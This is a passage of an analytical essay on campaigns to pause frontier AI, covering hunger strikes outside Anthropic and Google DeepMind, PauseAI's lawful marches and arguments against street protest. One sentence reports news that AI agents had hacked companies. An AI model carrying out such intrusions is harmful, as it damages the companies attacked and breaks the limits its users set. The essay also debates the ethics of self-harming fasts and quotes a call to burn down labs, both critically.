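A conditional demand is easier to accept because it requires no immediate action. Executives who say they would like to slow down usually add that they cannot do it alone because a rival would overtake them. Trazzi accepts that point and asks only what they would do if it were no longer true. One reader of an online debate about the strikes, though sceptical of hunger strikes, thought this very smart because DeepMind could agree with little risk, since its rivals would not, and the movement would still have a major publicity win.

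But the condition also means that a chief executive could make the promise and never have to keep it, since no company has to stop while another major company keeps training. Trazzi's original wording also left open which companies count as major, what counts as halting, and who would check. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the strikes who also expects AI to kill everyone by default, thought it extremely unlikely that all the companies would agree unless the US government told them to. He suggested asking Hassabis to ask the government to stop everyone. Samin is probably right about a single promise, but several would be worth more. If every major company made the same promise, together they would meet the condition, and the debate would then be about verification.

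Trazzi went on to organise Stop The AI Race (2026), which took the demand to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with a march in March 2026. By then the demand was conditional on every other lab in the world "credibly" stopping too, with independent auditors checking compliance. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined a later march that July because he admired the demand's elegance, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

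### Why stop eating?

A hunger strike outside a company's office is direct action because it confronts the company itself. It isn't civil disobedience, since fasting on a public pavement is generally legal and obstructs nobody. Unlike protesters in a blockade, who try to disrupt the company's work, hunger strikers bear nearly all the harm themselves and rely on someone inside the building to care about their suffering.

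A hunger strike is usually aimed at a particular person, who traditionally gives way because he does not want to watch someone starve or have the public blame him for it. Reichstadter wrote to Amodei personally and spoke of the danger to his own children. A fast also gives reporters a new number every day, whereas a blockade that police clear in an afternoon is news only once. Reichstadter chalked the day count on his board, and the press used it. Wilkins had "day nine" in his headline, and ThePrint opened with day 13.

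A hunger strike can also show that the striker is sincere. Most people who say that AI may soon kill everyone go on living as if it won't, and outsiders notice. Trazzi complained of a mismatch between the gravity of the danger and what people were doing about it, and described the strike as "aligning actions with beliefs". Going hungry for a month is much harder to fake than signing a letter, so it shows that the striker believes in the danger, though not that he is right.

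Anthropic was a less obvious target than OpenAI, since many people worried about AI consider it the more careful company. Trazzi defended the choice shortly before starting his own fast. He argued that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more argument inside the company than at one where few do. Amodei had also talked publicly about the risks and would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly. Trazzi thought a meeting was more likely there than at OpenAI, where guards already knew Stop AI from the protest in which it chained the doors. His reasoning depends on people at the target company having a conscience, which implies that the tactic works best against the companies protesters object to least.

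According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi said his model was Gandhi, who fasted several times during India's struggle for independence. He had found a brief PauseAI protest frustrating and thought the way to pressure a company was "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". The comparison flatters Trazzi, who had only Sheremet and some friendly passers-by behind him. Gandhi had a mass movement, and the British and Indian leaders he was pressing had to consider what his followers would do if he died.

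Climate fasts are a closer precedent. Transformer notes that individuals in Germany, the UK, Australia and India have gone on hunger strike in recent years to make governments listen to them about the climate. Reichstadter held a similar fast in Miami in 2022, asking the mayor to declare a climate emergency. That demand was mostly symbolic, and the mayor had voters to consider. In San Francisco, Reichstadter asked a private company to give up its main business. His request for a meeting with Amodei was the only one there close in scale to the Miami demand.

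### Objections from people with the same fears

Much of the sharpest criticism came from people who were themselves worried about AI. Samin said he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not begun. He thought a hunger strike needs a just demand, a group of supporters, a sensible strategy, and a target who must either give in or look like a villain, and that these strikes fell short. He argued that the public did not yet see halting AI as a cause worth starving for, so people would learn from a fast only that someone was very frightened. He thought they needed to hear that scientists shared the fear, and why. Samin called Reichstadter's approach "vibe-protesting". After speaking to him before the fast, Samin thought Reichstadter was acting from a sense of what was proper, with no real account of how the fast would change anything.

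Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him. He had not cast Hassabis as a villain, and he was asking for something that Hassabis could reasonably say, given his past statements about safety. Business Insider had already run two pieces, and he had given three interviews in a day. He also thought the health risk was small at the lengths they had reached, with medics nearby at King's Cross. (He fainted within days of writing this.)

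Reichstadter might not have minded Samin's description. In an interview with Shadrach on day 16, he said he could not live with himself if he let society sleepwalk into disaster. He did have a rough theory that sacrifice can change a country's mind, and he cited the Birmingham children's march as proof. But he was alone on Howard Street, whereas by his own figure about 5,000 children went to jail in Birmingham.

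Someone who talked to Trazzi before he started his hunger strike told him that the threat did not work, because DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die, and if he was, the movement would lose a capable person. As this critic recalled, Trazzi answered roughly that others might join if he went first, and Sheremet then did. Another critic thought this a poor defence, since recruits who were unwilling to die would add nothing to the threat, and those who were willing would be taking a greater risk than Trazzi.

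The objection is sound if a fast is meant to coerce, but three of the four men were fairly clearly not trying to do that. Sheremet and Shadrach announced roughly how long they would fast, and Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to. Only Reichstadter's fast was open-ended, and he also stopped. A limited fast makes more sense as a way to get attention, which Shadrach said plainly was his aim.

Some readers objected on ethical grounds. One, on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, said that Reichstadter's fast looked closer to delusional self-harm than to legitimate protest, and reported the post about it to the moderators because attention might encourage imitators. Others did imitate him within days, though none is known to have suffered lasting harm. Another reader told Samin that he would give his own life for even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction, and that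 the arithmetic was trivial. A third wanted a firm rule against such sacrifices, because people have so often martyred themselves for nothing and because someone already suicidal could use the same arithmetic as an excuse. The third reader's position seems wiser, especially for a movement whose members often believe that the world is about to end, but it is not a reason to oppose a fast that ends when a doctor says so.

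### What followed

Anthropic had not responded publicly by mid-September. One commenter thought the silence helped the protest, because chief executives look unfeeling when they say nothing while people starve outside their offices.

Trazzi had more success with staff. He said that employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support, and that he had spoken with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who was vaguely sympathetic. This persuaded at least one doubter that the strike was doing some good. But Samin said that some people at DeepMind were already deeply pessimistic about AI, and he doubted that talking to a hunger striker would change what they did at work.

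The strikes received wide coverage for so few people, though it was not always favourable. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) quotes the Telegraph's headline, "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) also lists The Verge and Sky News. His post of 8 January 2026 introduced a 22-minute documentary that he offered as his considered reply to Samin.

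Less than two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he answered, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause if everyone else did. On the page for its March protest, Stop The AI Race presented the exchange as a success and concluded that "Public pressure works."

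Hassabis's answer is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but advocating a pause is less than promising that DeepMind will join one. It is also doubtful that the hunger strikes led to the answer. Hassabis was replying to a journalist four months after the fasts, and he said he was already on record as wanting the companies to collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. Chang's question does resemble Trazzi's demand, and the publicity may have helped prompt it, but that is a guess. Amodei also told the Davos audience that he would prefer a slower pace. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that he thought a deal for rivals to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.

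The organisers made some use of the remark. During the strikes, a supporter had argued that only one chief executive needed to respond, because the rest would then look bad. Samin had doubted this, but Stop The AI Race tried the approach anyway, announcing in its call for the March protest that Hassabis had taken the first step and that it was now the others' turn. Semafor reported that by July 2026 Hassabis was calling for government oversight and, if tests found major risks, a possible coordinated slowdown. But that same month Trazzi put Google back on the list of companies to march against, explaining that what chief executives say they "expect" to do is not a commitment.

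## The case for lawful protest

Trazzi took up fasting partly because he thought a short PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. PauseAI's leaders hold such protests to show politicians how many voters want AI development paused, and don't expect them to make a company stop work. They think that breaking the law would put those voters off.

### Three organisations with one name

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Its first members met on weekly calls, and some later started groups in their own countries. By mid-2026 the network had groups in more than 15 countries, and its total budget over those three years was less than $600,000. Meindertsma now sits on the board, and Maxime Fournes runs the international organisation, PauseAI Global. Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years, then built up the French chapter without pay.

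PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller, used to be a division of PauseAI Global. It is now one of several national chapters that raise their own money but share a charter and a message. PauseAI US, run by Holly Elmore, is fully independent of PauseAI Global and cooperates with the other chapters only informally. All three want governments to agree on an international pause in developing the most advanced AI. They all insist on nonviolence, and PauseAI US has published the most detailed rules on obeying the law.

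### Turning agreement into pressure

Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is "broadly popular" with Americans and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. The polls support a slightly weaker claim. In the 2023 surveys that Stop AI cited, most Americans wanted AI to slow down. In a more recent British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. People can want slower progress or more rules without wanting to halt the training of new models, and none of these preferences necessarily affects how they vote.

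Stop AI also believes the public is on its side. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, one of its organisers said PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but not to the general public. Stop AI takes this as a reason to confront the government. PauseAI thinks politicians have heard very little from the public on the subject, and that this is easier to fix.

PauseAI asks people to imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears a good briefing on AI risk, believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean opposing an industry that her own government is courting, and no constituent has written to her about the issue. If voters had been sending her letters for six months, the same briefing might persuade her to act. PauseAI says it encountered this problem at a conference it held in the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member, agreed with its position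 but asked for more public support. Politicians say this to many campaigners, so it doesn't prove much, but PauseAI's explanation of why a member would hesitate is believable.

Fournes adds an argument from his time in finance. A fund manager keeps his clients if he loses money in a year when everyone does, but goes out of business if he loses money alone. Politicians who call for a pause before anyone else risk failing alone. A large, respectable crowd reduces that risk, much as a full restaurant seems a safer choice than an empty one.

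The main reason to stay within the law is that lawful protest can draw a crowd that looks like the electorate, and only such a crowd can reassure a cautious politician. PauseAI UK says many of its members had never campaigned before, and it counts this as a strength. Such people might come to a march, but few would risk a criminal record.

PauseAI also relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians notice movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Arrests are good evidence of commitment, which is partly why Hallam wanted so many of them. PauseAI hopes to show commitment in a way that asks less of supporters, who look up their representative, write a letter, and consider the reply when they next vote. A letter is weaker evidence than an arrest, particularly since PauseAI now has a tool that lets people send one in under a minute, but far more people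 will write one.

PauseAI lists association with "violent or illegal factions" among the things that could destroy its legitimacy, and says the damage would be catastrophic if it did not act fast. This groups sit-ins with assaults, but evidence that violence ruins movements would not show that sit-ins do. A better argument against sit-ins is that PauseAI UK could lose political allies. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments, and some of them might not have signed alongside people awaiting trial.

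PauseAI Global sees some use for radicals. It borrows a scheme from the American organiser Bill Moyer, in which a lasting movement needs ordinary citizens, reformers inside institutions, "change agents" who organise the public, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda. PauseAI wants to be the change agent. It accepts that radical activists can widen the range of ideas people will consider, a positive radical flank effect, but it refuses to ally with anyone whose tactics might undermine its own work.

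### Signed agreements and vetted signs

PauseAI US described its rules in a public statement in November 2025. According to WIRED, OpenAI had just told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a reported threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, and PauseAI US wanted people to know that the two groups were separate.

Volunteers at PauseAI US must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. The group says its mission is to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". Organisers plan each protest in consultation with the authorities and any security staff at the site. They check the signs and sometimes reject one, for example because it shows blood, which could be taken as a hint of violence. They also ban figures of speech that could sound like a threat. One volunteer is assigned to make sure the protesters don't block the pavement.

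Like PauseAI, Extinction Rebellion talked to the police before its protests, but Hallam's reason was to keep mass arrests calm, while PauseAI wants no arrests. PauseAI, which worries about taking up too much of the sidewalk, differs even more from Stop AI, whose members refused to move to the sidewalk in February 2025.

The rules predate the split over law-breaking. PauseAI US applied its own standards to the joint protest it held with Kirchner's No AGI on 12 February 2024. It says it has not worked with Stop AI since Kirchner and Reichstadter founded that group.

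PauseAI Global controls its chapters mainly through its brand. Every member signs a code of conduct, chapters send important press requests to the central team, and PauseAI Global can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. These rules don't bind former members or people who never joined. WIRED's report on the threat listed Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI together as groups whose supporters had demonstrated outside AI companies, and a hurried reader could easily have taken them for one movement.

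### What De Simone learned from environmental politics

PauseAI rejected the climate movement's roadblocks but kept much else, including its distrust of industry. De Simone began his career in environmental policy, and he told Transformer that it taught him not to trust an industry or let it "set the narrative". Climate campaigners learned this from oil companies such as Exxon, which he said had knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels. He complained that some people who work on AI safety still divide the companies into good and bad ones, when all of them are in the same race. Trazzi showed roughly this attitude when he approved of a fast outside Anthropic on the grounds that its employees care more than most.

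PauseAI also builds local chapters and holds repeated street protests, hoping each will draw a bigger crowd. In Germany, a volunteer travels to a new city, helps locals hand out flyers for a first event, and then brings the new group into a monthly call. These methods predate the climate movement, and PauseAI itself credits Ella Baker, who trained local organisers in the American civil rights movement. But Extinction Rebellion would recognise the ambition to fill Westminster with marchers. Miller has described a possible future in which a serious AI accident brings a million people there and the prime minister has to open negotiations.

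De Simone also said that climate change, his old field, "has become politically polarized in the US", and that PauseAI had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs". If one party adopts the pause, the other will have a reason to oppose it. An international treaty also needs support that lasts longer than one government. PauseAI US therefore aims its messages at both parties, and PauseAI UK sticks to its single issue and uses neutral language.

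Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that PauseAI's request is easier than that of climate campaigners because it doesn't ask people to stop using energy and only asks companies not to develop the next generation of AI. That is true for most households but less true for governments, many of which are counting on AI for economic growth.

Miller admires the British campaign against slavery more than any other movement, and he says it changed the public's mind very quickly. It was quick for a movement that took on a large part of the economy. But Transformer points out that the ban on the slave trade came 20 years after the main abolition committee was founded in 1787, and slavery itself ended roughly three decades after the ban. Activists who expect AGI within a few years can't wait that long, which is probably the biggest weakness in the case for patient, lawful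 campaigning.

### The main protests, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office. Campaigner Alistair Stewart organised it, and Miller turned up. "There were just the two of us," he told Foot. A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people.

In late February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised a march through London's King's Cross. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, had set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. The group wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies that would make binding decisions on AI, which is close to Extinction Rebellion's third demand of 2018. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes the group as nonviolent and opposed to neither technology nor AI.

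The march peaked at about 300 people, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The protesters walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, briefly stopped traffic on a main road, and ended with an assembly where small groups discussed their fears about AI. Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about a lot but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". PauseAI called the march the largest AI safety protest so far.

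In March, Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched on AI companies' offices in San Francisco to demand a conditional pause. It used the same lawful method as PauseAI but aimed at company bosses, whereas PauseAI prefers a treaty that binds the companies whether or not their bosses agree. San Francisco's protests did not grow steadily afterwards. Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally on 17 September, the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference.

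The widest lawful protest, "Freeze AI Now", took place on 20 October 2026 in 50 American cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched that August, organised it. The nonprofit wanted a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reports that students in Boston planned to walk out of class for a national freeze and more public oversight. About two dozen people came to the protest outside OpenAI's headquarters, some with signs about data centres' water use.

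Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names 18 partner groups, including Stop the AI Race and the Sunrise Movement but not PauseAI. Sunrise had helped organise the sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office two months earlier, so a partnership might have conflicted with PauseAI US's own rules. The list suggests how the polarisation De Simone fears could begin. It includes the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE but no obviously conservative organisation, and the two senators Irreplaceable quotes in support are Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders.

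Irreplaceable uses the campaign for a nuclear freeze as its model, recalling that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This skips several years, as the two governments did not sign a treaty to scrap a whole class of missiles until 1987. The freeze campaign is still a better precedent for an AI pause than most climate protests, because the marchers wanted rival powers to jointly stop building nuclear weapons.

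On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause on advanced AI. One marcher, a 33-year-old called Chris, admitted to Anadolu Agency that his fear of superintelligence sounded crazy, but said that many experts shared it (*Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds.

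Miller had said earlier in the year that attendance at his protests was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, February's 300 marchers would have become about 730 by late November, so either report is consistent with his estimate. But he would not have his million marchers until around the end of 2032, so his plan depends on the accident to speed up growth.

### Are lawful protests too easy to ignore?

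Elmore has conceded part of Trazzi's complaint about small, brief protests. She said in 2024 that PauseAI US's protests were often very small, because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

PauseAI UK replies by citing its results with politicians. After the open letter to Google DeepMind, it proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which took place in December 2025, and several of the MPs who had signed the letter spoke. The letter arose because Google had not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the timing is the main evidence for that. These results came mostly from letters and meetings, so they are a good argument for lawful campaigning but don't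 show that the marches added much.

Events in September 2026 gave a better test of PauseAI's long-held theory that some shock would suddenly make people care and that a movement had to be ready beforehand. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, and newspapers reported that AI agents had hacked companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot, and the group demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September. The same day Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government had to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology.

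So the shock came, and the organisation was there to receive the newcomers. But the warnings Haigh mentioned came from people who develop AI, and Miller credited Coxon with the surge. Even if 1,000 people marched in November and all of them had joined in September, they would be at most one in 20 of the new supporters. Extinction Rebellion's lawful event in 2023 was, by its own count, about 60 times as large as a march of 1,000, and the government still did not meet the group's demands. PauseAI can answer that it asks less of the public than climate campaigners do, but it has not yet shown that a government will do more for a smaller crowd.

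### Do broad coalitions blur the demand?

The other common objection is that a march big enough to matter will fill up with people who want something else. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation. His example was the water used by data centres. Anton Leicht, a writer, opposes building any mass movement and expects one to confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals.

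The February march drew people with different concerns. Marchers often brought up data centres and water, and one musician wanted a licence for each legitimate use of AI. An academic who had won a court case against Apple gave a speech about corporate power that hardly mentioned AI. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, thinks the climate movement copes with this variety because everyone in it wants to slow and reverse global warming. She wondered whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a comparable goal.

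De Simone replies that people can join PauseAI US for any reason as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. An illustrator who fears for her income and a programmer who fears extinction can both ask for a pause. PauseAI UK adds that its demand is hard to water down because it is in the group's name. PauseAI Global also says that at the assembly after the February march, people who had come because of AI's present harms settled on a pause of their own accord. It bases this claim on its own impression of the day, and those people had just spent an afternoon marching behind PauseAI's speakers.

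The two organisers of that march held their next large marches separately. On 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's march, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along much the same route from the BBC to Downing Street, carrying giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills reports that they wanted state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres, and that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Marching separately kept PauseAI's demand clear, but it split the turnout at Downing Street into two smaller crowds.

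## The case against street protest over AI risk

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously would not join any march, because they think a protest movement modelled on the climate movement would hurt the cause even if no marcher blocked a road. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published on 3 September 2025, makes the fullest argument for this view. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, wrote it just after PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind had made national headlines in Britain.

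Leicht thought AI safety had two political assets, governments' respect for its experts and spontaneous public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He doesn't object to public pressure, but he would rather it came from small groups that each speak for particular people with a particular complaint, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

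### The missing scientific consensus

One critic in an online debate about PauseAI called its approach a "cargo cult", meaning that it copies the climate movement's outward form without what made that movement work. Climate protesters have scientific agreement behind them. A bystander who doubts an Extinction Rebellion banner can look up what climate scientists think, but one who looks up AI will find experts disagreeing, and may dismiss the person blocking the door as a doomsday preacher. The critic compared protesting over AI to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century, before scientists agreed about climate change.

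AI experts disagree about fundamental questions, while climate scientists have no comparable dispute about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. *Artificial Debates* cites two Pew surveys in which 47 percent of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public. In 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence.

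But the Pew figure measures mood. A researcher can be excited about AI on balance and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median answer in one of the surveys that Stop AI misreported. Experts don't agree on how large the danger is, but a demand for caution only needs many of them to think it isn't negligible. (Protesters who claim 99 percent can't use this reply.)

Scientific consensus also did less for climate campaigners than the critic assumes. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate, recalls that advocates kept repeating that 97 percent of scientists agreed, expecting public pressure to follow, but that arguments about people's own lives worked better. It also says that consensus did reassure policymakers, and that AI may move too fast for anyone to build one. So the objection probably matters more for lobbying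 policymakers than for street protest.

### Jobs, water and the Sanders bill

Leicht mainly worries that other causes will take over the movement. He thinks the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw large crowds, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those complaints have more supporters and simpler remedies, and he expects the movement's demands to centre on them in time. Nguyen, the former climate activist, shares this worry.

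There is good evidence that warning of extinction is a poor way to recruit people. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 14 for human extinction, the lowest of all.

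Leicht adds that useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology does, and that movements are bad at changing their demands. His example is a limit on training runs at 10²⁵ operations, the cap Stop AI first proposed, which he considers basically unworkable now. A road safety campaign can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths fall, but a leader who wants to drop an old demand about AI can't show that the risk of extinction has fallen. So far, activists have been more flexible than this argument predicts. By November 2026 the crowd outside Anthropic wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement and had stopped talking about GPT-4.

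A bill in the US Congress was an early test of the capture argument. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building data centres until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" to describe deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. The article concluded that people worried about catastrophe were very junior partners in the coalition.

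Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, argued that such a coalition would settle for a domestic ban on data centres, which nearly all its members want, because an enforceable international treaty would take years and win few votes. He thinks an American pause without a treaty would be worse than no pause, because the money, chips and researchers would move to countries where voters have less control. On this account, a weak pause differs from a weak carbon tax, which still cuts some emissions.

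The bill was somewhat better than his theory suggests. It would have banned the export of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against existential risks, one of the provisions he expected a broad coalition to drop. But it offered no route to a treaty. It also had almost no chance of passing, so nobody had to bargain over the details.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply, argues that an anti-AI movement is coming regardless, so people who fear extinction should get involved and steer it. It also predicts that American security officials will resist a pause that binds only their own country and push for an international one. Leicht agreed that the movement is coming but not that these people could steer it. He argued that they might have enough influence to damage their own reputation but too little to get a treaty written into the bill. He also thought the prediction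 about security officials was unreliable, particularly under the Trump administration.

Others think the everyday complaints lead towards the larger one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners can build support for far-reaching AI rules on concerns people already have. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres all come from a few unaccountable billionaires gathering too much power. That argument may well hold a coalition together, but it doesn't answer Leicht, since a government could tax the billionaires, protect jobs and still let companies build superintelligence.

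Sanders is the best evidence that steering can work. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the next month he talked about extinction on national television and in the Senate. But they persuaded him in an office in Berkeley, so his example offers little support for marches.

### Guilt by association

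*Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with PauseAI's goal and calls its members good, thoughtful people. But it argues that the public increasingly sees activists as people who attack artworks, block roads and lie for their cause, and that PauseAI's slogans and pickets make it look like another such group. The post includes no polling. One reader replied "huge if true" and complained that the analysis was too shallow to change anyone's mind.

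Leicht makes a more careful argument that few politicians know much about AI safety, so they will judge everyone who talks about it by the most visible people who do. Opponents can then quote a protester's worst remark against a policy expert, especially if the same donors fund both. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones when outsiders can tell them apart, but doubts that outsiders could do so in AI safety.

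The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, encountered this problem early. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. The episode embarrassed the centre, but there is no sign that governments stopped listening to it.

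The politicians who signed PauseAI UK's open letter are better evidence, and they weaken the case against protest, since the group is best known for its demonstrations. Gabriel Alfour goes further in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), arguing that policy groups worry too much about respectability when most politicians have never heard of the danger. He devised a campaign for ControlAI, which lobbies against superintelligence. The campaign's team of three talked openly about extinction and persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. So groups that make frightening claims don't necessarily lose their access to politicians. But ControlAI made its claims in meetings, and nobody has shown that it could have persuaded as many parliamentarians after chaining a door shut.

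Leicht also fears that organisers will make real public support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he credits this partly to opposition that politicians believed was spontaneous. If paid organisers had stirred it up, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it. Some of this has since happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship that included former climate activists and required online creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed such efforts as propaganda paid for with "dark money". That charge is harder to make convincingly against the 800 or so local groups that oppose data centres, whose members can cite their own electricity bills as a reason for opposing them.

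### Left, right and centre

A veteran of campaigns to cut emissions argues in *The current AI strategic landscape* that the polarisation De Simone of PauseAI US wants to avoid is almost inevitable and already under way. Leicht sees a different danger in the pause's appeal to both Sanders and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican, which he thinks will scare off the moderates whose votes any law needs. Within hours of the data centre bill's release, moderate Democrats were calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht concluded that this radical flank had no moderates to help, because nobody in the centre wanted even a milder version of the policy.

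*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in an experiment across several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made people less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. Politicising AI therefore reduced polarisation, contrary to what De Simone and Leicht fear, but it also discouraged the people a movement would need. The messages concerned jobs and automation, so the results may not apply to warnings of extinction.

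The usual reply is that silence won't keep AI out of party politics. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour the industry. If people worried about AI say nothing, voters will hear mainly from the companies. Experts can at least avoid making things worse. *You're an AI expert, not an influencer* advises them not to post about unrelated partisan issues, since opponents can use one such post to discredit everyone in the field. Protest organisers can't enforce that rule on everyone who attends a march.

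### What insiders won and lost

People who work quietly inside governments and companies have more documented results than the protesters do. Transformer lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to share information about their models, and the transparency and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from leading companies and inspired similar institutes abroad. Researchers inside the companies won computing power for safety work.

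Much of this didn't last. President Trump rescinded the executive order, and EU lawmakers delayed and cut back the AI Act's main provisions. Social Change Lab's researchers see this weakness as a reason to build a movement. They describe most advocacy so far as expert-driven, slow and cut off from the public, and argue that only outside pressure will make companies and lawmakers as cautious as voters want. *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), which sets out the group's case in Waging Nonviolence, cites Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone warfare, after Google employees protested.

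*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the lost AI rules with Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates social media. Parliament kept the act despite lobbying by technology companies and a repeal petition signed by half a million people, and ministers have since strengthened it. The essay credits voters of all parties who care about child safety. That explanation is plausible, but politicians already feared those voters, and no AI march has yet produced a similar group. It's also not clear that demonstrations would have saved Biden's order, which his successor could cancel with a signature.

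Local opposition has produced the largest results of any public pressure on AI. By the same essay's count, it stalled more than $156 billion of data centre construction in 2025. In Pennsylvania, a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a project entirely, in the same period that PauseAI's London march drew 300 people. Leicht argues that angry coalitions are good at blocking things and bad at writing new law. The record so far supports him, since these campaigns and the 2025 Senate vote all blocked something. This ought to help protesters seeking a pause, which partly involves blocking, but a pause also depends on a treaty, which would be new law.

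In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) wants to keep the most delicate AI policy out of the public eye for now. He suggests that donors on both sides could fund efforts to persuade politicians to talk about other issues while experts work out a compromise. He admits that the democratic objection to this troubles him greatly, but replies that elected representatives deserve a chance to act first and that voters can judge the results later. The promise of a later judgment will not be very reassuring to people who expect superintelligence within a few years. The plan also requires companies that are willing to compromise, and Leicht accepts that if they refuse, their critics have good reason to go to the public.

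### Climate campaigners on both sides

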